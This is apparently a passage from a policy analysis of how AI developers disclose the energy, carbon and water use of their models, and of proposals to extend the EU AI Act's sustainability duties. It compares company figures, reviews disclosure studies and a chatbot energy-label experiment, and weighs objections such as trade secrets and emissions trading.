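OpenAI first gave a figure in June 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average query used 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method. For *Inference Water and Energy Use*, Chun, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) sampled 0.1% of the queries to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026 and traced each sampled query to the servers that processed it. The median query used 0.33 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used by cooling and idle equipment.

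In some respects this is better evidence than Google's. The sample includes images and audio, and the study estimates the water that power stations use. For American sites, the team matched each request to the regional grid in the hour it ran, instead of using a yearly average. However, its data-centre records cover just over a quarter of OpenAI's capacity for running models, and the other sites could be less efficient.

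The study is also relevant to the dispute over "N/A" entries in the Code of Practice. OpenAI doesn't own its data centres, but it obtained site records from three cloud providers. Suppliers evidently can provide such data when an important customer asks, although the Code's exemption concerns energy for training, and a small developer has less bargaining power than OpenAI.

### Why the figures can't be compared

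| | Mistral | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 400-token text response | Median text prompt, length not given | Median query: text, image or audio |
| Electricity | Not published | 0.24 Wh | 0.33 Wh |
| CO2 equivalent | 1.14 g | 0.03 g | 0.15 g |
| Basis for electricity emissions | Local grid | Clean-energy purchases deducted | Regional grid, by the hour in the US |
| Hardware manufacture in the carbon figure | Yes | Yes | No |
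| Water | 45 mL, including suppliers | 0.26 mL, on site only | 0.002 mL on site, 0.91 mL for electricity generation |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's. If Google's figure is calculated from the local grid's emissions, it rises to 0.09 grams per prompt and the ratio falls to about 12. The remaining gap could come from longer answers, a larger model, different assumptions about hardware or less efficient servers, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributes. A reader who looked only at the headline figures would conclude that Mistral is by far the dirtiest of the three, when its figure may be higher mostly because it counted more of its emissions. This gives the next company to disclose a reason to leave some out.

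Disclosure is worse for water. Meta is the only one of the four largest American data-centre companies that discloses the water used to generate its electricity. That was about 24 times the water its data centres used directly, according to a calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). In OpenAI's medians, the ratio is about 455. These ratios differ too much for anyone to estimate a full water footprint from Google's 0.26 millilitres with any confidence.

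The electricity figures from Google and OpenAI are the most comparable, since both cover whole servers, idle machines and overhead. But the two companies measured different mixes of tasks, more than a year apart, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.33 watt-hours doesn't show that Gemini is more efficient.

### Beside the Act's energy entry

Here are the two disclosures of 2025 next to what the Act requires in a provider's file:

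| | AI Act file (Annex XI) | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One model | One model | An app that runs on several models |
| Energy for training | Required, measured or estimated | Not published | Not published |
| Computation and time for training | Required | Not published | Not published |
| Energy in use | Probably required in some form; the Code accepts computation instead | Not published | Published per median prompt |
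| Carbon | Not required | Published | Published per median prompt |
| Water | Not required | Published | Published per median prompt, on site only |
| Materials | Not required | Published | Not published |
| Who can see it | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Anyone | Anyone |

The Act's requirements and the companies' disclosures cover almost entirely different things. The only overlap is energy in use, where the Act is least clear. Publishing either document would not have exempted a provider from completing its energy entry. Mistral suggested that companies could be required to publish the impacts of both training and a single response.

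Mistral will have to document the energy use of Mistral Large 2 if the model is still on the market in August 2027, the deadline for older models. The model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption because its licence allows only research use.

### How many developers disclose anything

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic count of environmental disclosures for AI models. It covers 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, drawn from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI, and sorts them into three groups based on the papers, fact sheets and announcements published with them. For the first group, developers stated energy use or emissions (direct disclosure). For the second, they published the amount of computation used in training or released the model itself, so that outsiders could make an estimate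 (indirect disclosure). For the third, they disclosed none of this.

No model before 2019 came with a direct figure. Disclosure then improved until 2022, when 10% of that year's models had a direct figure. It fell after that, as companies began to treat their models as commercial secrets, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new models again had no disclosure at all. If anything, the count overstates disclosure. "Direct" includes rough estimates from a chip's rated power, and "indirect" includes models whose parameters are public, even though parameters don't show how much electricity the training used.

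The team measured use with data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Among the 20 most-used models in May 2025, one had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure. By volume of text, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to the one with direct disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues conclude that most users have no information about the impact of the models they use. That is probably true, but the OpenRouter data can't prove it, because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. It also counts text rather than users, so one company that uses a model heavily can count as much as thousands of individuals.

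When companies don't disclose energy use, unreliable figures circulate instead. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the claim that a query takes 3 watt-hours or ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim to a 2023 remark about costs by the chairman of Google's parent company, combined with a figure for the energy used by a search that Google published in 2009. The claim may have been plausible at the time, given what Google's numbers imply for May 2024, but newspapers were still printing it in 2025.

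A later count also found little disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal, found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water used for their final training run. Among the large American technology companies, only Meta gave any environmental information about building its model. It reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes of CO2 equivalent based on local grids, and zero after counting its clean-energy purchases. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 studies, also describes the impacts as largely undisclosed, but it cites Luccioni's work for this rather than making its own count.

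Disclosure about data centres has improved a little. Microsoft's latest environmental report gives water and power figures for individual locations. De Vries-Gao told Axios that this level of detail was a significant improvement. EU rules require authorities to keep such figures confidential. Amazon still doesn't publish how much electricity it uses.

Outsiders still mostly estimate the energy use of closed models. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm, released a method that gives a range for a model's energy use instead of a single number. A range is a more honest way to present an uncertain estimate, but it doesn't replace measurement.

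### What an energy label does to users

Publishing a figure changes consumption only if somebody acts on it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested whether an energy grade affects which chatbot people choose. They recruited 365 people in the United Kingdom online and paid them £1 each. Participants chose between two fictional chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. A control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade modelled on the EU's label for household appliances, an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini.

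In the control group, 4.7% of people chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who saw the energy grade. Klesel and Messer correctly report that the odds of choosing it rose more than twelvefold, but this is easy to misread because the share of people who chose it rose about eightfold. The grade had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment.

The size of the effect is partly due to the study's design. The three-star chatbot had no advantage in price, speed or anything else, so hardly anyone in the control group had a reason to pick it. Real small models are often cheaper and faster, and some people already choose them, which leaves less room for a label to make a difference. The study also used only one task, with nothing at stake, and a lawyer checking a contract might ignore the grade.

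The energy grades had an unintended effect on satisfaction. Both chatbots used the same model, but among people who had seen the grades, those who chose the "efficient" chatbot gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, compared with 6 for the other, and rated its quality lower (5 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers perceive worse answers.

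That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the energy grade caused the low expectations. The three stars alone could have caused them. Participants also chose their own chatbot, so those who picked the efficient one may have been harsher judges. Assigning the chatbots at random, with and without each kind of rating, would settle both points.

Klesel and Messer also looked for a rebound, in which people who have made a green choice feel free to use more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts. But they calculated that their sample gave them little chance of detecting one, and a session of about ten minutes is too short to show whether habits change.

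An energy label could produce a worthwhile saving. Mistral found that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size. If the F-rated chatbot were ten times the size of the B-rated one and used ten times the energy, the experiment's shift toward the B-rated one would cut total consumption by about a third. The real saving would almost certainly be smaller. Of those who saw the label, 61% still chose the F-rated chatbot.

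The label would have to appear where people pick a model, so it would have less effect in services that pick the model for the user. Showing the energy grade without a crude quality score, or alongside a real advantage such as speed, might avoid some of the disappointment, though nobody seems to have tested this. The label would also need one compulsory method for calculating energy use. Google's two calculations for the same service, 0.10 and 0.24 watt-hours, could easily earn different grades, and a company free to choose its method would have an incentive to submit the lower figure.

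## Proposals to add sustainability duties and the case against them

The most detailed proposals for mandatory public disclosure come from Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), and his co-authors. He wrote two papers in 2024 with Nicolas Alder, Kai Ebert and Ralf Herbrich, and a third in 2026 with Ebert and two specialists in AI's energy use, Boris Gamazaychikov and Sasha Luccioni. Their proposals range from fuller reporting to limits on how much energy AI companies may use.

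### Reporting the energy a model uses in operation

In 2024 the group asked the Commission to name inference in Annex XI, and in Annex XII so that business customers would receive the inference figure. Alder and colleagues would also abolish the open-source exemption, require providers to report water use, and make all climate-related figures public. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) adds that deployers should report how many queries they run, for example each month. That would help where customers run a model on their own machines. But if they use it through a website, the provider already counts queries for billing, so reports from thousands of customers would only duplicate its records.

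Deployers would also have to estimate the emissions that their use of AI causes. Suppose an oil company uses AI to find a field with 10 million barrels. Burning that oil releases about 4.3 million tonnes of CO2. AI's share could range from close to zero, if the company would soon have found the field anyway, to the whole amount, if it would never have found the field without AI. The company could defend either figure, so a regulator would learn little from the report.

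*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes amending Article 53(1) to make providers publish yearly totals for the energy, carbon and water of each AI system. To let outsiders check the totals, providers would also publish the number of queries, the spread of energy use between queries, and the share of answers retrieved from storage instead of newly computed. They would also state where their servers process queries from each region. Location matters because the same amount of electricity causes ten times the emissions on one of the two example grids in the first section as on the other.

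The best argument for this proposal is that the available figures for energy use per query differ so widely. The 2026 paper cites an outside estimate of 18 watt-hours for a medium-length prompt to GPT-5, whereas OpenAI later measured a median of 0.33 watt-hours per query. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and a median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding queries use. Still, figures that differ by a factor of 55 are too far apart to use for planning a power supply.

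The paper also shows why one average per company isn't enough. In tests by the AI Energy Score project, reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer, used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. (The paper's conclusion gives only the range for the most extreme models, 150 to 700 times.) If a service used reasoning for 10% of its answers, and each of those took 30 times as much energy as an answer without reasoning, they would account for 77% of its consumption.

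Even this proposal would leave out much of a developer's computing. According to figures that Ebert and colleagues cite, final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, and research and development took 64.5%. Reporting on final training and inference would therefore have covered little more than a third of the budget.

### Assessing and limiting consumption

The 2024 paper by Ebert and colleagues also proposes a sustainability impact assessment for every AI system, whatever its risk class. Developers would compare several designs, including simpler statistical methods or no AI at all, and would have to choose the greener one if its performance was comparable. A bank that wants to predict late payments might find that a simple regression works as well as a large neural network. The effect of the rule would depend heavily on what "comparable" means. If the network is right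 in 91% of cases and the regression in 90%, a developer could defend either choice.

They argue that the Act already requires part of this assessment, because its risk management rules cover fundamental rights. Article 1 lists environmental protection beside democracy and the rule of law, and neither of those has its own article in the Charter. The group reasons that lawmakers are unlikely to have mistaken all three for Charter rights, and so must have meant "fundamental rights" more broadly in this law. This argument is better than one based on Article 37 of the Charter alone, but it doesn't explain why negotiators removed the environment from Article 9. The group concedes that, even on its reading, providers of high-risk systems wouldn't have to document the results.

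Staigvilas would instead allow a system to be classified as high-risk because of its high energy use or emissions. Providers of large image generators would then face stricter rules, but most of these rules, such as those requiring human oversight and checks for bias in training data, would not save electricity.

For data centres, Ebert and colleagues want the EU to copy Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. That law set PUE limits between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on a site's age, and required sites to run entirely on renewable electricity from 2027. It also requires operators to tell customers each year how much energy they used. This duty would be especially useful for AI, because developers that rent their chips could no longer claim to lack the data.

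The same paper lists three measures for the longer term:

- Companies would limit AI training, and some inference, to hours when the grid has power to spare. A 90-day training run that paused for four hours a day would take 108 days.
- AI companies and data centres would have to create new renewable sources for their additional demand. Unlike buying certificates from an existing wind farm, this would add clean power to the grid.
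- The largest users would receive tradable energy budgets. If two companies each had a budget of 100 gigawatt-hours and one used only 80, it could sell the other 20, and their total would stay at 200.

Of the three proposals, only the budgets would cap consumption, and they are the least developed. The paper doesn't specify the size of the cap or how it would be divided. A cap on European data centres would give companies a reason to move their computing abroad, and a cap on models would need the measurement method that the Commission hasn't adopted.

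### Labels, benchmarks and a right to avoid AI

*Green AI and AI Act* (Rivero Silva, Chinarro Vadillo and Prieto Andrés, 2025) proposes that benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models, deduct points for energy use and other environmental impacts, so that developers competing for high scores have a reason to reduce them. Whoever set the penalty would largely decide the ranking. Suppose one model scores 90 and uses 1 watt-hour per task, and another scores 85 and uses 0.2. With a penalty of 10 points per watt-hour, the second model wins by 83 to 80. With a penalty of 5, the first wins by 85 to 84.

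The paper presents this as an amendment to the AI Act, but the Act doesn't cover the organisations that run benchmarks, many of which are outside the EU. It argues for leaving the details to self-regulation because specialised EU legislation might soon be out of date, but concludes that self-regulation won't be enough without incentives and sanctions. Its other proposal, a consumer label, would rate the data centres where a model runs, so a wasteful model in an efficient data centre could get a good grade.

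Ebert and colleagues (2026) propose a label that rates each model from one to five stars, based on standard tasks run on identical hardware. Providers would show it on their websites and before users sign up. They would make the label compulsory by amending the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a repairability score for goods. Ebert and colleagues cite studies in which energy labels led people to buy more efficient appliances, and the chatbot experiment in the previous section suggests that a label could also affect which model people choose.

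Their most original proposal is a set of user rights. Search engines would have to offer a lasting option to turn off AI summaries, and other software would have to work without "unnecessary" generative AI. People who want AI could choose a "green model", the one with the best energy score in the provider's range. Reasoning would be off by default. In the example above, halving the share of answers that use reasoning would cut consumption by 37%, although some users would repeat their questions because the first answer was worse.

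The word "unnecessary" would cause problems because the paper applies it to tasks that users can typically complete without AI, such as writing text or code, which make up most chatbot use. The right would be easier to enforce if it applied to any AI feature that a company adds to existing software, whether or not anyone considers it necessary.

### What other countries require

The same 2026 paper compares the EU with nine countries. (Its abstract counts eleven jurisdictions, which includes international cooperation.)

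| Jurisdiction | Main rules that affect AI's energy use | Energy duty for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Reporting by data centres from 500 kilowatts | Yes, but confidential |
| Japan | Energy reports by large users, including data centres; PUE target of 1.4 by 2030 | No |
| China | Efficiency standards for data centres, without public reporting | No |
| United States | General environmental law, with weaker federal enforcement; some state rules | No |
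| United Kingdom | Energy and emissions reports by large companies | No |
| Canada | Clean-electricity rules; some provinces restrict grid connections | No |
| India | Power to set standards for heavy users, not yet applied to data centres | No |
| Brazil | Tax breaks tied to renewable power and water efficiency; reporting bill pending | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Emissions reports by very large emitters | No |
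| Singapore | Energy reports by large users; carbon tax from 25,000 tonnes a year | No |

None of these countries goes further than the EU for individual models. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not their energy use or computation. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a 2024 US Senate bill, proposed federal studies and a voluntary reporting system but lapsed with that Congress. The comparison leaves out South Korea, whose general AI law took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't quite prove that the EU is alone.

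The EU is behind some other jurisdictions on data centres. Japan can fine operators under its efficiency rules, while the EU is still consulting on minimum standards. Unlike a reporting duty, Singapore's carbon tax gives large emitters a direct reason to cut emissions.

### Is energy law the better place?

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, so one objection is that rules on electricity belong elsewhere. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) calls this the "separation path" but doesn't name anyone who supports it. EFCA (2024), the European federation of engineering consultancies, comes close to this position. It wants the EU to rely on existing regulation first, then on incentives, and on new or stricter rules only as a last resort.

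The Commission has largely chosen to address sustainability outside the AI Act. Abnett reported for Reuters that the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, promised a package on data centres' energy efficiency. The 2026 amending regulation left the AI Act's environmental provisions unchanged. Governments had favoured a similar approach before the Act passed, when the Council's position left sustainability to voluntary codes.

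The objection is strong against limits on consumption. A kilowatt-hour used for a chatbot does no more damage than one used for video streaming, and energy regulators know far more about both than the AI Office does. The objection is weaker against reporting duties, because reporting under energy law can show what a building uses but not what a model uses across many buildings, some of them outside Europe. Staigvilas also points out that Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies. That doesn't require any particular duty in the AI Act, but it undermines the idea that a product law should ignore the environment.

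Financial law also offers a precedent, since the EU's regulation on crypto-assets requires issuers to publish information on the climate impact of the system that validates transactions. According to Vixio's *MEP Pushes For MiCA-Style Disclosure Rules For AI Technology*, Eero Heinäluoma, a Finnish Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants similar rules for AI. González Casares, a Spanish colleague from the same group, complained in *AI and energy consumption* (2024) that the AI Act contains no provisions on AI's energy demand, overlooking the energy entry.

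Le Goff argues that the other laws are also inadequate. He considers most existing rules voluntary or badly enforced. He notes that the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive imposes no sanctions of its own, although it leaves penalties to the member states. Another directive requires very large companies to identify and reduce environmental harm in their supply chains, which could include their data centres. But it isn't designed for AI, and the EU has since postponed and narrowed it. Reviews of new data centres consider one site at a time and so miss their combined effect.

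These criticisms are mostly fair, but the energy entry, at least, is binding. Le Goff's recommendations, such as common metrics and impact assessments for data-centre projects, would build on existing EU rules.

### Doesn't emissions trading already cover it?

Economists often object to electricity-saving rules because the EU's emissions trading system already caps emissions from power stations. Operators need an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the number of new allowances falls every year. If AI companies save electricity, power stations need fewer allowances, and a steelworks or an airline can buy the spare ones, so total emissions stay the same. Ebert and colleagues cite emissions trading as a model for their energy budgets but don't discuss this problem, which affects the budgets more than it affects any other proposal.

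The objection holds for much of the electricity used in Europe, but not all of it, because the EU also removes some surplus allowances from the market. It doesn't apply to computing elsewhere. The fictional model in the section on data centres used 42 of its 120 gigawatt-hours in the EU, so the European cap would cover only about a third of its electricity. The cap also doesn't cover water, minerals or chip factories in Asia, and it doesn't help a town whose grid lacks the capacity for another data centre.

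### Would the figures reveal trade secrets?

The confidentiality clause for data centres is based on this objection. Microsoft and DigitalEurope lobbied for the clause, as did Video Games Europe, another industry group, according to the Irish Examiner. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete it, but Investigate Europe reported that the Commission intended to keep it largely intact. The French Green MEP David Cormand told Euronews (2026) that it was one thing for Microsoft to protect its interests, but another for the Commission to copy its demands into law.

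Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. That would work for a few hundred data centres, but a general rule would be more practical for models, since a provider might publish new figures every few months.

Ebert and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that nobody could work out a company's hardware and software from its inference energy, because too many other things affect the figure, including the model's size, how the provider groups queries and how efficiently the data centre is cooled. They are probably right, but they go too far in concluding that trade-secret protection doesn't apply. EU law protects information that is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret, whether or not a rival could reverse-engineer anything from it. The number of queries,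 which they also want published, would show competitors how fast a product is growing.

Lawmakers could require companies to disclose query numbers even if these are trade secrets, because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves room for laws that require disclosure in the public interest. They could weigh the harm of disclosure and reduce it, for example by delaying publication by a year. Energy per query is much less sensitive, since Google and OpenAI have already published it.

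### Who would bear the cost?

Since before the Act passed, critics have warned that new duties would slow innovation and burden small providers. France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument in 2023, when they called for self-regulation of foundation models. Rivero Silva and colleagues also cite concerns about overregulation, although they want the EU to be more specific about water and electronic waste.

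The cost depends mostly on which proposal the EU chooses. An impact assessment for every AI system would be hard to justify. In the earlier hiring example, one employer's use of the tool consumed at most 80 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about €16 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the assessment took a developer five days at €600 a day, it would cost €3,000. But with a thousand such customers, the electricity would cost up to €16,000 a year, and a more efficient design could save enough to pay for the assessment.

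A threshold would solve most of this problem. Gailhofer and his co-authors suggested setting it at a continuous demand of 10 kilowatts, or about 88,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which even the tool with a thousand customers wouldn't reach. Alder and colleagues propose that anyone who adapts a model should have to report only above a minimum amount of computation.

The effect on Europe's competitiveness depends on whether a rule applies to models sold in the EU or to data centres located there. A reporting duty for models applies to every company that sells in the EU, so it does not put a French developer at a disadvantage against an American one in the European market. However, the American company might release its product later in the EU, which would hurt European customers. Strict limits for data centres apply only to sites in Europe, so a company could avoid them by building in a country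 with dirtier electricity, which would be worse for the climate. Ebert and colleagues want an international agreement to prevent this but admit that the political conditions for one are poor.

### Would disclosure reduce consumption?

*Hope*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that without binding rules, AI companies have too little reason to put the environment before short-term profits. This is only partly true of electricity. Companies pay for it and already try to use less per answer, but they have much less reason to limit their total consumption if every additional answer earns money.

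Greater efficiency can even increase total energy use, an effect economists call rebound. If a company halves the energy per answer and cuts its price, and people then ask three times as many questions, consumption rises by 50%. The 2026 paper by Ebert and colleagues uses Google as an example. A search took 0.3 watt-hours in 2009, and a Gemini prompt took 0.24 in 2025, but the number of searches rose from 792 billion to about 5 trillion a year. If every search now used Gemini, total energy use would have grown about fivefold (the paper gives sixfold, which is the growth in searches). The example shows that volume can outweigh efficiency, but it doesn't prove rebound, because searches also increased as more people got smartphones, and Google doesn't use Gemini for every search.

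*The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) makes a similar argument about data centres. It describes an "efficiency paradox" in which operators have to keep rebuilding and enlarging their sites to report slightly better PUE and water ratios. For example, an operator can process queries in larger batches to use its chips better, but each increase in batch size saves less. To improve its ratios further, it has to invest in cooling, and the new equipment typically serves more AI. The paper supports this with an illustrative diagram rather than measurements from actual sites. The paradox isn't inevitable, because an operator can also improve its cooling without expanding.

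The three proposed remedies are useful even if the paradox is rare. Operators would have to show when they had saved electricity by using more water, or the reverse. The Commission would judge improvements against a baseline that includes local water shortages, and monitor whether growing demand cancelled out the savings. An operator that cut electricity use at a site in a dry region by evaporating more water could then no longer present this as a simple success.

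*Towards Planet Proof Computing* (Commins and Irion, 2025) proposes that the EU turn reporting requirements into binding targets to contain rebound. Targets for PUE or renewable power wouldn't contain it, because a site can meet them and still double its consumption. Only a limit on total consumption, or a price high enough to discourage use, acts on rebound directly.

Disclosure is still useful because governments need reliable totals to tell whether rebound is happening and to set a sensible limit. But according to Investigate Europe, the Commission considers only 80% of data centres' reported data accurate and reliable.

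### What the Commission could do without a new law

The Commission could carry out several of the proposals by delegated act. Most of the others would need an amendment to the AI Act or another EU law.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Text to change | Could the Commission act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy measured at server level | Providers of general-purpose models | Method under Article 53(5) | Yes |
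| Inference energy in the file and for customers | Providers of general-purpose models | Annexes XI and XII | Probably |
| Water use in the file | Providers of general-purpose models | Annex XI | Arguable |
| Energy figure for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Annex IV | Probably not |
| End of the open-source exemption | Providers of open models | Article 53(2) | No |
| Public figures for each model | Providers of general-purpose models | Article 53 and the confidentiality rules | No |
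| Impact assessment for all AI | Developers of AI systems | New provisions in the AI Act | No |
| Public figures for each data centre | Data-centre operators | Article 5(5) of the 2024 delegated regulation | Yes |
| Targets for efficiency and renewable power | Data-centre operators | Energy Efficiency Directive | No |
| Peak-hour limits and energy budgets | Large AI companies and data centres | New law | No |
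| Compulsory energy label | Providers of consumer AI services | Consumer Rights Directive | No |
| Rights to avoid AI or choose a green model | Search engines, platforms and software companies | Digital Services Act or new law | No |
| Energy penalty in benchmarks | Organisations that run benchmarks | AI Act, or none if voluntary | It could only encourage them |

The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". The spread of reasoning models, which use far more energy per answer, is a good example. Adding water use would be harder to justify on this ground, though the Commission could argue that denser AI servers need more cooling. A delegated act can't change the essential parts of a law, so the Commission couldn't use the annexes to make confidential files public or to cover exempt models.

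The Commission can also amend Annex IV, but only to add information that authorities need to check whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. None of those requirements concerns energy use. Requiring energy information in the documentation for hiring tools would therefore probably need new legislation, even though it looks like a smaller change than adding inference energy use to Annex XI.

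For risk management, the Commission could issue guidelines that adopt the broad reading of "fundamental rights". Providers would then have a reason to consider environmental risks, but guidelines don't bind courts, and a company could challenge a fine based on them.

The Commission could draw on existing work to develop a measurement method. Ebert and colleagues mention ISO/IEC TR 20226, a 2025 international technical report on measuring the environmental impact of AI. Le Goff points to the French standards body AFNOR, which has published 31 practices for AI that uses fewer resources. The Commission would still have to choose one boundary and one set of test tasks. If it added inference to the annexes first, providers could report figures as hard to compare as the ones they publish now.
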